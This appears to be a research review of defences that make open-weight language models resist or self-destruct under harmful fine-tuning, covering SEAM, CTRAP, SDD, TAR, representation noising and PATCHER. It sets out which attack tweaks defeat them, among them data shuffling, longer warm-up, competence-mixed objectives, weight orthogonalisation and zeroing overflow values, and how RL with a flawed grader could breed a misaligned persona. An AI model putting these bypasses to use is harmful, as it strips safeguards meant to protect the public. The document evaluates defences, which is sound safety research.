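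Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise people's professions but not their gender. Each simulated adversary got 50 attempts to teach it to recognise gender, with different learning rates, batch sizes and frozen layers. The blocked model learned gender about as well as a network with random weights, and it could still recognise professions. Sixteen inner steps were enough, even though the adversary could train for up to 1,000. A simpler method, which stripped information about gender from the model's internal representations, made no difference once the adversary had fine-tuned the model.

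The equivalent for personas would be a model that has trouble learning to be a villain. That is a reasonable goal, but the commenter instead proposes that the villain can appear but is stupid when it does. Three designs from 2025 come closer to the commenter's proposal.

### Three designs that collapse

The simplest self-destructing model needs only supervised fine-tuning. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) paired 8,000 harmful instructions with fluent answers on unrelated subjects. The model learns to answer a question about how to cyberbully a child with something like a short biography of J. K. Rowling. The researchers matched instructions and answers at random, then replaced any answer too close in meaning to its instruction.

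Chen and colleagues reason that harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more probable than whatever the model would have said before. An ordinary chat model would have refused, so it loses its refusals, whereas an SDD model would have written good prose about something harmless, so it becomes less likely to write good prose. The argument is weaker when it moves from this to a general collapse. The attack makes those answers less likely as replies to harmful prompts, but the argument doesn't show that the damage must spread to questions about history or arithmetic. Chen and colleagues do prove a theorem about general ability, but it shows only that accuracy falls under some settings of a simplified model. Experiments are needed to find out whether it falls in a real one.

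Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, build the collapse in directly. They define a collapse loss, which is low when the model predicts one fixed word, such as "error", regardless of the text before it. While aligning the model, they repeat the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on harmful examples. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way.
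2. Work out where one harmful training step would take the weights.
3. Measure the collapse loss at that imagined point, on ordinary dialogue.
4. Change the real weights so that the collapse loss there goes down, while the real model goes on giving good answers.

With the settings from the paper, the whole objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell_{\text{align}}(\theta) \;+\; 0.1\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - 0.1\,\nabla \ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

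The first term keeps the released model useful, and the second places a useless model one harmful step away.

The third design, SEAM, shapes the gradients themselves. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute one gradient on harmful examples, $g_h$, and another on benign ones, $g_b$. They then train the model until the two point in opposing directions, so that a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss. Their objective has three terms:

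$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The self-destruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$ is the cosine between the gradients, which training pushes towards −1. The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the loss on harmful answers, with a logarithm to keep it from dominating the other terms. An attacker then has to train the model further, which damages it more. The utility term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, using refusals written by GPT-4o. Without this term, the model lost most of its ability even before an attack.

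Lowering the cosine is awkward, because training has to know how the gradients themselves change when the weights change. That means second derivatives, and the full set of them (the Hessian) for a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. SEAM avoids computing it. For each gradient, only the change along a single direction matters, and two ordinary gradient computations are enough to estimate that:

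$$H_h d \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon d) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}, \qquad d = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h$$

Here $H_h$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss, the bars mark gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The direction $d$ is the part of the benign gradient that is perpendicular to the harmful one. The method moves the weights by $\epsilon = 0.001$ along $d$, recomputes the harmful gradient and divides the change by $\epsilon$. It does the same for the benign gradient with the roles swapped, divides each result by the length of its gradient and adds the two. Much larger or smaller steps made the estimate too inaccurate to be useful.

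### What harmful fine-tuning did to them

Wang, Zhu and Wang tested SEAM most thoroughly on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Their standard attack was 250 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful questions and answers. They scored harmfulness with a trained classifier, and general ability as the average over four benchmarks, including MMLU. Before the attack, the defended and undefended models both scored 5% on harmfulness and about 51% on ability. These are the averages of 20 runs after it:

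| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

After an attacker trained the SEAM model at a learning rate of 0.0001, it answered with strings of "the", "to" and "can". Training more slowly, at a hundredth of that rate, still destroyed the model by 50,000 steps. The researchers couldn't repair a destroyed model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples for 50 epochs, which raised its ability from 24.5% to 25.8% at best.

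The results on other models are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. An attack at a learning rate of 0.00005 compromised Llama-3.1-8B, leaving it with 12.6% harmfulness and 35.5% ability. An attack at 0.0001 compromised Llama-3.2-3B, with 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability. Undefended versions of both models were close to 80% harmful after the same attacks, so the defence still reduced harmfulness substantially.

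Weight orthogonalisation, a different attack, bypassed the trap without any harmful fine-tuning. It edits the weights to remove the internal direction that produces refusals, and it succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to the SEAM model, compared with 99% for the undefended one. The SEAM model had evidently kept the ability to give harmful answers, and the trap protected only against harmful fine-tuning. Further training on more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36%.

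CTRAP did well against supervised attacks on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, an undefended Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the CTRAP version. Across all three models and both purely harmful and mixed training data, CTRAP lowered the average rate from 25.1% to 4.0%. The evidence that the models collapsed is mostly training curves and a sample answer, which starts "There are no" and then repeats the word "error". Exam scores would be more convincing, since a low harmfulness rate could also come from a model that had resisted the attack.

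Fine-tuning on 100 malicious examples raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.3% to 80%, while the SDD version stayed at 0%. The rate counts only answers that received the worst possible score, so it could miss milder harm. Malicious fine-tuning also lowered the SDD model's score from 47.0% to 29.3% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and from 33.0% to 13.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model given the same training. But in the SEAM experiments, harmful fine-tuning lowered undefended Llama-2's general ability by only about two points, so SDD probably caused most of the drop.

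### A trapdoor that fires on text

*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a quite different mechanism. Language models run in number formats that have a maximum value, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in the usual one. The researchers rewrite part of a single attention head so that harmless text adds almost nothing to its calculations, while harmful text produces a number above the maximum. The overflow turns into invalid values that spread through the network, and the model stops working.

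This trapdoor fires when the model reads a harmful request, with no training involved. On models with 1 to 14 billion weights, it separated harmful from harmless test prompts almost perfectly. It also made fine-tuning impossible, even on harmless data, because every attempt failed at the first step with undefined gradients. A developer would therefore have to finish any RL before installing the trapdoor. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights and knows about the trick can look for abnormally large values and set them to zero.

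### The arithmetic of opposed gradients

SEAM's mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand, and the same arithmetic shows what would defeat it. If training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against some direction $u$, the benign loss changes by approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta u) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot u$$

In harmful fine-tuning, $u$ is the harmful gradient $g_h$. Suppose the harmful and benign gradients both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. At each step, the harmful loss then falls by $\eta$ and the benign loss rises by $0.8\eta$, which is the trap's intended effect.

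If the training objective rewards both harmfulness and competence, so that $u = g_h + g_b$, the benign loss changes by $-\eta(g_b \cdot g_h + g_b \cdot g_b) = -\eta(-0.8 + 1) = -0.2\eta$. By symmetry, the harmful loss also falls by $0.2\eta$. The model becomes both more harmful and more competent, and the trap only makes the harmful training five times slower. A cosine of −0.99 would make it a hundred times slower. The cosine must be exactly −1 for every small step that lowers one loss to raise the other.

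A toy model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this develops over a longer run. Let the benign loss be $\tfrac12 x^2$ and the harmful loss $\tfrac12 (0.8x + 0.6y)^2$, and start at $x = 1$, $y = -3$. Both losses are 0.5, both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.8. Harmful training alone ends at $x = 1.8$, $y = -2.4$, where the harmful loss is zero but the benign loss has more than tripled, to 1.62. Training on the sum of the losses takes longer but reaches the solution the attacker wants, $x = 0$, $y = 0$, where both losses are zero.

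How much competence does the objective have to reward? If the benign loss has weight $\lambda$ and the harmful loss has weight 1, then

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta(\lambda - 0.8), \qquad \Delta L_h \approx -\eta(1 - 0.8\lambda)$$

Both fall only when $\lambda$ is between 0.8 and 1.25. With less weight on competence, the model still degrades, and with more, it becomes less harmful.

Two of the tests of SEAM seem to fall on either side of this range. In one, the attacker added a benign loss with a weight of up to 0.2. Ability after the attack was 44.6%, hardly better than the 42.7% without the extra term, and harmfulness stayed under 10%. In the other, the attacker mixed harmful examples into benign data. With 20% harmful examples, benign data had about four times the weight of harmful data. The SEAM model kept its full ability, at 50.8%, but only 9.5% of its answers were harmful, against 76.6%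 for the undefended model. The calculation predicts both results for any cosine more negative than about −0.25, assuming gradients of equal length. The tests show that SEAM resists these two mixtures, but they are little evidence about the ones in between. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) classes SEAM, CTRAP and SDD together as self-destruction and calls such traps local. It reports that these defences fail when the attacker also trains for general ability.

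RL that rewards competence adds the second term automatically. RL follows an estimate of the gradient of expected reward, and a small enough step along that gradient can't lower the expected reward. If the model needs to be competent to earn the reward, such a step can't reduce its competence on the rewarded tasks. It could still damage abilities that the reward doesn't depend on. For example, RL on programming might ruin the model's French without affecting its scores.

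A reward for inaccurate answers wouldn't protect competence, since a model that outputs "error error error" could earn it. Researchers have also done harmful fine-tuning with RL, but the attacks on SEAM, CTRAP and SDD described here all used supervised fine-tuning.

### Why later training can disarm the trap

The coupling between the two losses holds only at particular weights. In the toy model, if $x$ stays at 1 while $y$ moves from −3 to 1/3, the benign loss doesn't change, because it depends only on $x$. The harmful loss falls to zero and then returns to 0.5. Both losses end where they started, but the cosine between their gradients is now +0.8, so a step of harmful training improves benign performance. A developer who checked only the two losses couldn't tell that the trap was gone.

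A real network has billions of weights and many more ways to change them without affecting its benign loss. Each update also changes the gradients. The developer trained the gradients to oppose each other before release, but ordinary training afterwards has no term that keeps them opposed. They may stay opposed for a long time, but that depends on the network's loss surface near its current weights, which someone has to measure.

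CTRAP depends on distance in a similar way. In one set of tests, the harmfulness rate after an attack was 2.2% with a simulated harmful step of 0.1, 12.2% with a step of 0.01, and 10.8% with a step of 0.5. Yi, Huang and colleagues think that steps that are too small or too large imitate a real attack poorly. If so, the trap works best when an attack moves the model about as far as the developers' simulated step did.

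There is some evidence that SEAM's trap is hard to escape. Wang, Zhu and Wang tried an attack that added a term pushing the two gradients back into agreement, and the model's ability still collapsed to 25.1% at a learning rate of 0.0001. But that attack did not directly reward competence, so it tested a different way of escaping the trap.

The first-order calculation also doesn't fully explain the collapse. It predicts that the model gets better at harmful answers and worse at everything else, but the destroyed SEAM model wrote gibberish in reply to harmful prompts too. SEAM's cosine also doesn't account for the gradients' lengths. A model with almost nothing left to learn from the benign data has a very short benign gradient, so a single small step can do little damage, however strongly the two gradients oppose each other. Most of the destruction probably happens further from the starting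 weights, where the straight-line approximation no longer holds. Opposed gradients may start the model in a bad direction without determining how badly it ends up. This makes the effect of a long RL run harder to predict, since the run could reach weights that neither the calculation nor the attacks have covered.

### Would a misaligned persona set it off?

All three designs define harm through examples of harmful requests and answers to them. A persona that emerges in ordinary RL would come from something else, such as programming tasks whose grader has loopholes. The model would self-destruct only if the updates from those tasks resembled the updates from harmful answers closely enough to reduce its general ability.

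SEAM does transfer between subjects. The researchers set the trap with seven categories of harmful content, then attacked with the other seven. At a learning rate of 0.0001, ability fell to 33.7%, so the trap mostly worked. At 0.00002 it was weaker, with harmfulness at 11.7% and ability still at 49.7%. But in every category, the attacker was teaching the model to comply with openly harmful requests. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests but misbehaved elsewhere. A model like that could develop a villainous character while keeping most of its refusals, so it might never move far in the direction that triggers the trap.

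A developer could try to derive $g_h$ from text in the villain's voice instead of harmful answers, so that any training that made the villain more likely would reduce general ability. This would be closer to the original proposal, except that the damage would affect every persona, including the Assistant.

That might be acceptable for a company training its own model. A sudden fall in benchmark scores would alert the company, which could then go back to an earlier copy of the weights. But scores are least likely to fall in the most worrying case. If RL rewards misbehaviour that takes skill, it favours updates that worsen the model's character without reducing its ability to do the task.

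Ordinary RL with a sound grader is the easier case. Its updates would resemble benign training, with $u$ close to $g_b$. In the example with a cosine of −0.8, each step would lower the benign loss by $\eta$ and raise the harmful loss by $0.8\eta$. As long as the coupling lasted, training that made the model more competent would also make it less inclined to give harmful answers.

The overflow trapdoor breaks under any training, even harmless training, but the other three designs held up well in short tests. After harmless fine-tuning, CTRAP models averaged 40.7% on school mathematics problems, the same as undefended models, and the SDD version of Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 47.0% to 49.1% on MMLU. Wang, Zhu and Wang ran a harder test, fine-tuning on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. The model's general ability score rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%, and it still refused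 98% of unsafe prompts in a separate test.

Those runs were far shorter than RL post-training, and none of the tasks was as close to real harm as finding security holes in a client's software. Training on such legitimate work might produce a gradient similar enough to the harmful one to lower general ability. A developer could check beforehand by computing the gradient on a sample of the new tasks and comparing it with the benign gradient. If the two point in opposing directions, the planned training is likely to reduce the model's general ability.

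The more likely accident is that benign training disables the trap. These tests mostly applied benign and harmful fine-tuning separately, each starting from the same defended model, so they don't show whether the trap still works after long benign training. A developer could check by copying the weights after RL and fine-tuning the copy on harmful data. If the copy becomes harmful but stays competent, the trap no longer works.

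## Does tamper-resistant training hold when harmful training continues?

Tamper-resistant training aims to make harmful training fail. This is more direct than the approach of a self-destructing model, which lets harmful training succeed but makes the result useless. If tamper-resistant training worked, a developer could weaken an ability once and worry much less about what later training does to it.

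### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It trains a large language model with the kind of inner and outer loop that Henderson and colleagues used on BERT-tiny. Tamirisa's team mainly used TAR to remove expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

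TAR starts with ordinary unlearning. For each token of hazardous text, training pushes the model's internal activity towards a fixed random vector, while training on harmless text preserves its other abilities. This step alone lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

The second stage is a loop, which the researchers ran 750 times:

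1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At points along the way, measure how confidently the copy predicts a held-out batch of hazardous text.
3. Compute the changes to the copy's weights that would make it less confident, and average them.
4. Apply the result to the original weights, together with an update that preserves ordinary abilities. Then discard the copy.

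The objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

For biosecurity, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was 1. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over every possible next token. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for changes in the model's internal activity on that text.

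The fourth step uses an approximation. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how each small change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction found at the end of the attack directly to the original weights.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to keep the attacker's prediction loss high, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps and then fall. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the simulated attacker from making progress throughout all 64 steps.

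They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long, and tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge:

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best other method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
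| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, so the model's typical probability for the correct next token never rose above about one in 1,100. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low through an attack, the attacked model's accuracy on everything else was low too, so some of TAR's resistance looks like the self-destruction described in the previous section. TAR protected refusals much less. After five attacks, jailbreak prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary chat model.

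Representation noising is a simpler defence that does not simulate an attack. *Representation Noising* (2024) proposed it for developers who have no control over a model once others have its weights. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective with three parts: make the model worse at predicting harmful answers, keep it good at harmless tasks, and push the internal activity that harmful text causes towards random noise. This is meant to leave nothing useful for an attacker's training to build on. In the original tests, a model fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers still refused more than 90% of new harmful questions.

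### The same attack with the data shuffled

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models their developers had released. At the time, the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues first shuffled the attacker's data, which the original code for representation noising always presented in the same order. They changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They did the same with three of the original attacks on TAR. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. With five runs each, the most successful run of every attack raised accuracy above 60%.

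Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. Replacing the researchers' own training code with a widely used library was enough to make representation noising no better than no defence. Against TAR, the most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the step size grows from near zero. One of the original attacks on TAR had 30 steps of warm-up and sometimes failed. With 100 steps of warm-up, followed by a gradual decrease in step size, it recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

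Qi and colleagues examined the gradients to find out why some attacks failed. In those attacks, the first few gradients were enormous and the loss shot up. They suspect that the oversized early updates wrecked the model, causing the attacks to fail. A longer warm-up shrinks the early updates, and the loss then falls smoothly to zero. This closely resembles the behaviour that TAR's uncertainty loss was chosen to avoid, in which training is difficult at first but then progresses easily.

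Tamirisa and colleagues have since found that their software had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks shuffled their data in orders already used in training the defence. With the fault corrected, they report that TAR resists the attacks consistently for 500 steps but unpredictably by 1,000. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, which is far fewer than 5,000 but still an improvement on earlier methods. One of these, LLMU, failed in under 20 steps of the same attack.

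The averages in the table above also make the defence look stronger than it is. If twenty attacks failed and left accuracy at 27%, while six succeeded and raised it to 62%, the average would be only 35%, even though an attacker needs just one success. Even in the original paper, attacks that trained a small adapter largely broke TAR. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes, where a certificate states which tools the burglar is assumed to have and for how many minutes.

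A defence can also leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. The first TAR model did no better than guessing on the standard test of biosecurity questions, but it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material that had slipped into their harmless training data. A second version no longer has the problem, but it responds cautiously even to innocent biology questions.

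The other result is harder to dismiss. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second TAR model only on the harmless biology text that the defence was designed to preserve, and the model regained most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Representation noising failed after training on just 100 harmless examples. Two sets of examples had this effect, and one of them gave the assistant a different identity and tone without including any harmful requests. Harmless text can't have taught the models these abilities, so both defences must have suppressed the abilities without removing them. Of the results in this section, the one from the identity examples bears most directly on personas, because changing who the assistant was supposed to be was enough to undo a safeguard against harmful answers.

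TAR held up in a gentler test. Fine-tuning the model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy by five points, but its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, the learning rate was a tenth of that in the attacks above, and economics is less related to biosecurity than harmless biology is.

### What the defences have in common

*One Step to the Side* added general ability to the attacker's training objective. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the objective purely harmful and changed only how long the attack lasts.

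They first sorted fifteen defences by what each is meant to do to the attacker. Twelve anchor the model, meaning they try to keep it from learning harmful behaviour. These include TAR, representation noising and, despite its name, the method from *Self-Destructing Models*. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, are the self-destructing designs.

A second classification groups the defences by their training loss. Every defence includes an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which keeps the released model safe and useful. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates for what the defences do beyond that.

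Six of the defences protect a region around the released weights. They train the model to stay safe under the worst disturbance $\delta$ from some limited set $\Delta$:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) \;+\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on harmless tasks. The disturbance may apply to the weights or the internal activity. One method in this group does no training and extends the change that safety training already made to the weights.

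Representation noising is one of the methods that try to remove useful information from the model's internal activity in response to harmful text. It can only act on the activity that exists when the developer applies it, and further training can build new representations.

The look-ahead template simulates an attack and then penalises something about the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

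TAR and CTRAP both have this form, but they penalize different outcomes in the attacked model $\theta'$. TAR's penalty $R$ is low if the attacked model still can't answer hazardous questions, and CTRAP's is low if it can't do anything. Five defences use this template, and a sixth combines it with information removal. SEAM and SDD use the remaining template, which couples harmful learning to the loss of general ability.

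Each of these losses represents the attacker with a finite value, such as a maximum disturbance or a number of simulated steps. After release, the attacker chooses the actual value, and training no longer includes any of these loss terms.

A one-dimensional example shows why a short test can mislead. Suppose a defence reduces the slope of the harmful loss from 1 to 0.01, but only over a stretch of length 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of plain gradient descent moves the attacker 0.001 along that stretch. After 500 steps the attacker is halfway across and the loss has fallen by only 0.005, so the defence appears to work. After 1,000 steps the attacker reaches the end, and each further step lowers the loss 10,000 times as much as before. Optimisers such as Adam, which most attackers use, rescale small gradients and would cross the flat stretch sooner.

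### Three epochs of harmful training

Zloczower and colleagues tested the prediction by applying six of the defences to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Three protect a region around the weights: Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training, VAA disturbs the weights and concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst, and the third is an unlearning method the researchers adapted to harmful answers. Booster and CTRAP simulate one step ahead. SDD was the only coupling defence tested.

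The attack trained an adapter on 9,000 harmful questions and answers three times over, in 3,375 steps. The researchers ran it at three learning rates on every defended model (72 runs) and on the four undefended models for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for the harmful request.

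All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to the score after three epochs. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most runs, the defences also caused little delay, because harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model.

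"More harmful than at release" is a low bar, since a rise of 0.022 from a very low score would hardly interest an attacker. The attacker also wants a capable model, and the runs differ a good deal in that respect. These four are all at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
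| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer released. Perhaps the defence had damaged the model and the attack repaired some of the damage. On Zephyr, CTRAP's trap lowered accuracy by about seven points, which is inconvenient for the attacker but far from a collapse. Yi, Huang and colleagues reported good results after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, a small fraction of what this attack used.

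Among the runs where harmfulness recovered, VAA on Qwen3 is the best case for the defenders, because the final model had little ability left. But harmfulness peaked before the end of the run, so the attacker could have stopped earlier, and testing only the last checkpoint would have missed the peak. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing tamper resistance, therefore tracks safety and ability throughout fine-tuning.

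The clear exception is Zephyr defended with VAA, which stayed harmless at every checkpoint and every learning rate. But before the attack it scored 24 points lower than the undefended Zephyr in general ability, so it would have been much less useful to ordinary users. A longer attack might still have made it harmful.

The experiment has other limits. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact scores could shift, although differences between seeds do not explain 72 results in the same direction. The experiment used only one dataset and one attack objective. The researchers also used the same 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. The six defences they tested did not include TAR, SEAM or any defence that removes information.

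The gap matters little for TAR because of how Qi and colleagues broke it. SEAM's trap, by contrast, still worked in a harmful training run of 50,000 slow steps. A balanced mixture of harmful and useful training may threaten SEAM more than a longer attack would.

The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that an attack of 10,000 fine-tuning steps on a small model costs about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed grows with model size, so it is unclear whether large models would be harder to break.

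### Longer rehearsals

If defences fail because the simulated attacks are too short, developers could simulate longer ones. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen signs that this would help. As they lengthened TAR's simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the model resisted a 1,000-step attack for longer. They also found that an early version of TAR failed when an attacker trained the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and biosecurity accuracy reached 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to TAR's training lowered the accuracy to 29.7%.

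The obstacle is cost, because TAR has to run a new attack for every update of the original weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gets round this with a method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack, of 300 steps in the main experiments, and records the total change in the weights as an attack vector $\delta$. For the next 1,000 updates, it trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that vector added:

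$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

It then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the cycle 15 times. The whole procedure took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

The paper also has a theorem about the length of the simulated attack. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error between the update that the defender makes and the ideal one, $T_{\text{train}}$ the number of simulated steps, and $T_{\text{test}}$ the number of steps in the real attack. For small learning rates $\eta$ and $T_{\text{train}} \le T_{\text{test}}$,

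$$\sigma \;\le\; \eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term, which is the argument for PATCHER. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack, however long the rehearsal. If all three constants are 1 and $\eta$ is 0.001, a 300-step rehearsal gives a bound of about 0.3 against a 300-step attack and about 1.7 against a 1,000-step one. Rehearsing all 1,000 steps would only lower the second figure to 1. The guarantee that an update helps requires $\sigma$ to be below 1, so the theorem offers no assurance against an attacker who keeps training. Because this is only an upper bound, it also doesn't show that the defence must fail.

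In the main test, the attackers trained every weight of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Across three sets of harmful prompts, the attacked model complied with an average of about 51% of prompts if it had first received ordinary safety training, and 21% if it had received PATCHER. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER lowered the attack's success rate on one of these sets from 90.7% to 56.4%.

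The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. The figures for the small model come from a single language model's scoring, under which PATCHER cut the success rate by about three fifths. When the researchers gave the answers to four other judges, PATCHER still ranked first under all four, but the reduction shrank to about a quarter. Under one of them, the rate fell from 21.6% to 16.9%.

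Several changes to the attack also weakened PATCHER. Raising the learning rate fivefold brought the attack's average success rate to 64%, compared with 80% against ordinary safety training. Switching to a different optimiser raised it to 45%. PATCHER kept its advantage when the attacker took more steps on the same 1,000 examples, but the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. The benefit of longer rehearsals levelled off at about 300 steps, possibly because a simulated attack and a real one on different data diverge as they get longer.

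*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* shows that earlier defences were weak partly because the simulated attacks used in training were weak, which a developer can feasibly fix. But nobody has tested PATCHER against the attack that Zloczower and colleagues used. PATCHER's standard test trained the model on about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, whereas theirs used 27,000. An attacker who has the weights can also respond to longer simulated attacks by training for even longer, and the developer can't then strengthen the attacker's copy.

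### From copied answers to rewards

All these defences were tested mainly by training the model to imitate harmful answers written by someone else. RL can reinforce only what the model produces, so a defence that fails against imitation might still hold against RL. For example, a TAR model that responds to hazardous questions with nearly random tokens would rarely produce a harmful answer for RL to reinforce.

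One experiment comes closer to RL. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of one relative to the other. The PATCHER researchers used it as an attack, training the model to prefer a harmful answer over its own refusal, and followed it with ordinary harmful fine-tuning. PATCHER's advantage disappeared, with attack success rates of 45% and 42% in two settings, compared with 47% and 41% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER had been trained against attacks that imitate harmful answers, and it protected much less well against training that also makes refusals less likely. GRPO also makes low-scoring answers less likely, so a defence meant to survive RL should probably be trained against RL. This is only weak evidence about RL, because the harmful answers in the experiment still came from a dataset.

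Qi and colleagues' finding about the first few steps also suggests that TAR may not hold up under RL. If TAR works by making early updates explode, it gives little protection against training that starts with small updates, and RL is usually set up to change the model in small steps.

The results with harmless data matter more for a developer's ordinary RL, in which nobody is attacking the model. Training on harmless biology restored most of what TAR had suppressed, so RL on legitimate biology tasks might do the same by accident. The economics test suggests more distant subjects are safer, at least for short and gentle training.

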